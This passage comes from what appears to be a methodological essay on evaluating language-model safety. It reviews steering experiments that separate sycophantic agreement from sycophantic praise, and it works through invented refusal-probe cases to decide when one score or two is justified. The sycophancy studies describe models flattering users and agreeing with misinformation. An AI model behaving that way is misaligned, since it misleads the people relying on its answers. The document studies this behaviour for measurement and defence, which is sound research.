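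For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. The difference is a direction in activation space. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it answered new questions, and recorded how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

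| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These results support the view that agreement and praise are separate. Sycophantic agreement was close to zero before steering, so it had plenty of room to rise when the researchers increased praise, but it rose little or not at all.

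The steering evidence for two kinds of agreement is weaker. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single agreement dimension would produce the same pattern. Increasing it would raise agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its maximum, and decreasing it would mainly lower agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

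A harder test on TruthfulQA questions avoids part of this problem, because Qwen3-30B already agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its responses. In that test, steering changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The directions for the two behaviours almost coincide in the early layers (cosine 0.99) but are nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Results in long conversations were mixed. The sycophantic direction made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but both directions increased its changes of position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

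Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for finer divisions within sycophancy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, with system prompts that described a warm, ingratiating, conflict-avoiding or neutral persona. From layer 14 onwards, a linear classifier identified the persona from the activations every time. An AI judge that read only the responses and chose among five conditions was right 57.8% of the time overall, but only 18.7% of the time for the conflict-avoiding persona, which is about chance.

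The perfect separation could simply reflect the different system prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to produce each mode, and the classifier was still 96.7% accurate. But the wording of those situations also differed, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting regularities in the text. Removing the directions specific to a mode changed the output by less than 7% of the possible effect, and they did not test whether steering could turn one mode into another. The study shows that the model represents these situations differently, but it is much weaker evidence than the praise experiment that the modes are distinct behaviours.

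### Internal directions and differences between models

Finding two directions inside a model does not imply that models vary along two dimensions. Every model might have separate mechanisms for agreement and praise, but if developers who reduce one also reduce the other, the two behaviours will rise and fall together across the pool. Steering can show that the behaviours can be changed independently, but not that they vary independently among released models. Conversely, models can differ consistently in how well they suit a scaffold without having any internal direction for it.

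Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each person had their own factor structure, and most of these structures differed from the one that described the group. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well, so a good fit to the group doesn't show that its members share that structure.

For some attributes, variation within one subject is equivalent to variation between subjects. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of height, since a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Evaluators could run a similar check on language models by steering one model along an internal direction until its pass rate on the agent probes fell to that of a model lower on the second dimension, then comparing which probes each model failed. Similar failures would suggest that the internal direction and the dimension across models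 are related. If the steered model failed different probes, the direction and the dimension would need separate names.

### The agent probes, step by step

The two invented cases below start with the same 60 models and 12 agent probes. The added probes measure a new trait in one case, while the second dimension comes from the scorer in the other. The limits in the first column come from data simulated with a single trait.

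| Check | New construct | Format effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of models, sum of squares (limit 78) | 171 | 166 |
| Average residual correlation among added probes (limit 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Fall in deviance with a second trait (limit 3) | 34 | 30 |
| Estimated correlation between the two traits | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Residual correlation with buried requests in chat | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Residual correlation with direct requests to an agent | 0.01 | 0.13 |
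| Residual correlation between scaffolds with separate scorers | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Correlation with new probes, 20 models from unseen families | 0.70 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the models' ranking changes far more than chance would explain, even after the evaluators subtract the average gap. The evaluators would still examine the residuals if the ranking had changed no more than expected by chance, because a trait unrelated to refusal can leave the scores unchanged.

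In both cases, the added probes still correlate with one another when the old trait is held fixed. Leaving out pairs that share an email template barely changes the average residual correlation, so near-duplicates are not the cause. The evaluators could have stopped and reported one score if the average had been within its limit and simulations had shown that the test would usually detect a dimension large enough to matter.

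A structure with two correlated traits fits better than one with a single trait, and it better predicts results for families left out of the fitting. Although the traits correlate at 0.83, models with the same original score still differ enough on the second trait to affect which one someone deploys. The evidence up to this point does not distinguish the two cases.

**Artifact checks.** The evaluators start with checks that need no new runs. They read the transcripts of surprising failures, compare the added probes with original ones of similar difficulty, and repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time and within each generation. They then run the crossed design from the section on prompt format, along with a second scaffold with its own scorer.

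In the format-effect case, model B was scored as failing eight of the 12 agent probes. The transcripts show that in six of those eight it stopped work without explicitly refusing, and the scorer had accepted only explicit refusals. When the evaluators instead score whether the agent carried out the harmful request, B passes 10 of the 12. Across the pool, the average residual correlation falls to 0.02 and the sum of squares to 63. The second dimension disappears, so the evaluators report one score from all 52 probes, with 87% for A and 85% for B.

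In the other case, the added probes' extra correlation remains after rescoring. They share it with probes that bury the request in chat, but not with probes that make a direct request to an agent. The trait therefore concerns where the harmful request appears, so "agent safety" would be the wrong name for it and "resistance to buried requests" a better one.

In a replication on 20 models from unseen families, the old and new agent probes correlate at 0.70 once the original trait is removed (95% interval 0.37 to 0.87), consistent with the expected 0.74. In the pilot deployment, adding the new score raises the explained variance from 25% to 49%. Simulations with only one trait rarely produce a gain above 5 percentage points.

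Finally, the evaluators fine-tune several open models whose scores on each set have room to rise or fall. Training on buried requests raises the pass rate by 25 points on new buried requests and by 2 points on the original scale. Training on direct requests raises it by 15 points on the original scale and by 3 points on buried requests. The evidence now supports a new construct on either view of validity.

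### One score, two scores or no verdict

Evaluators should report one score when the extra dimension disappears after they correct an artifact, or when it is too small to change any decision. If they combine the sets for convenience even though they measure two traits, they should call the result an index and publish its weights.

Two scores are justified when the dimension remains after the artifact checks, reappears with new probes and new families, and predicts an outcome that the old score does not. In the new-construct case, A and B both score 85% on direct requests, but on buried requests A scores 92% and B scores 33%. Twelve probes give only a rough second score, so the evaluators should include the new buried requests before ranking models with similar scores.

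Interventions such as fine-tuning and steering strengthen the case for a new construct, but outsiders cannot perform them on many closed models. Evaluators who cannot intervene can still report two scores as useful predictors and leave open whether the models have two distinct attributes.

Sometimes the evidence does not support either choice. Suppose the evaluators can find only 12 models from new families, and the replication correlation is 0.40. Its 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.79, so the result is compatible with both no shared trait and full replication. The choice also remains unsettled if the added probes all use one scaffold and one scorer, with no crossed probes, however many models take the battery. In both cases, the evaluators should keep the original score unchanged, publish the pass rates on the added probes separately, and list the checks they could not run. They should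 not average the two sets in the meantime, because readers could not tell whether B's lower score came from its safety or from the scorer.
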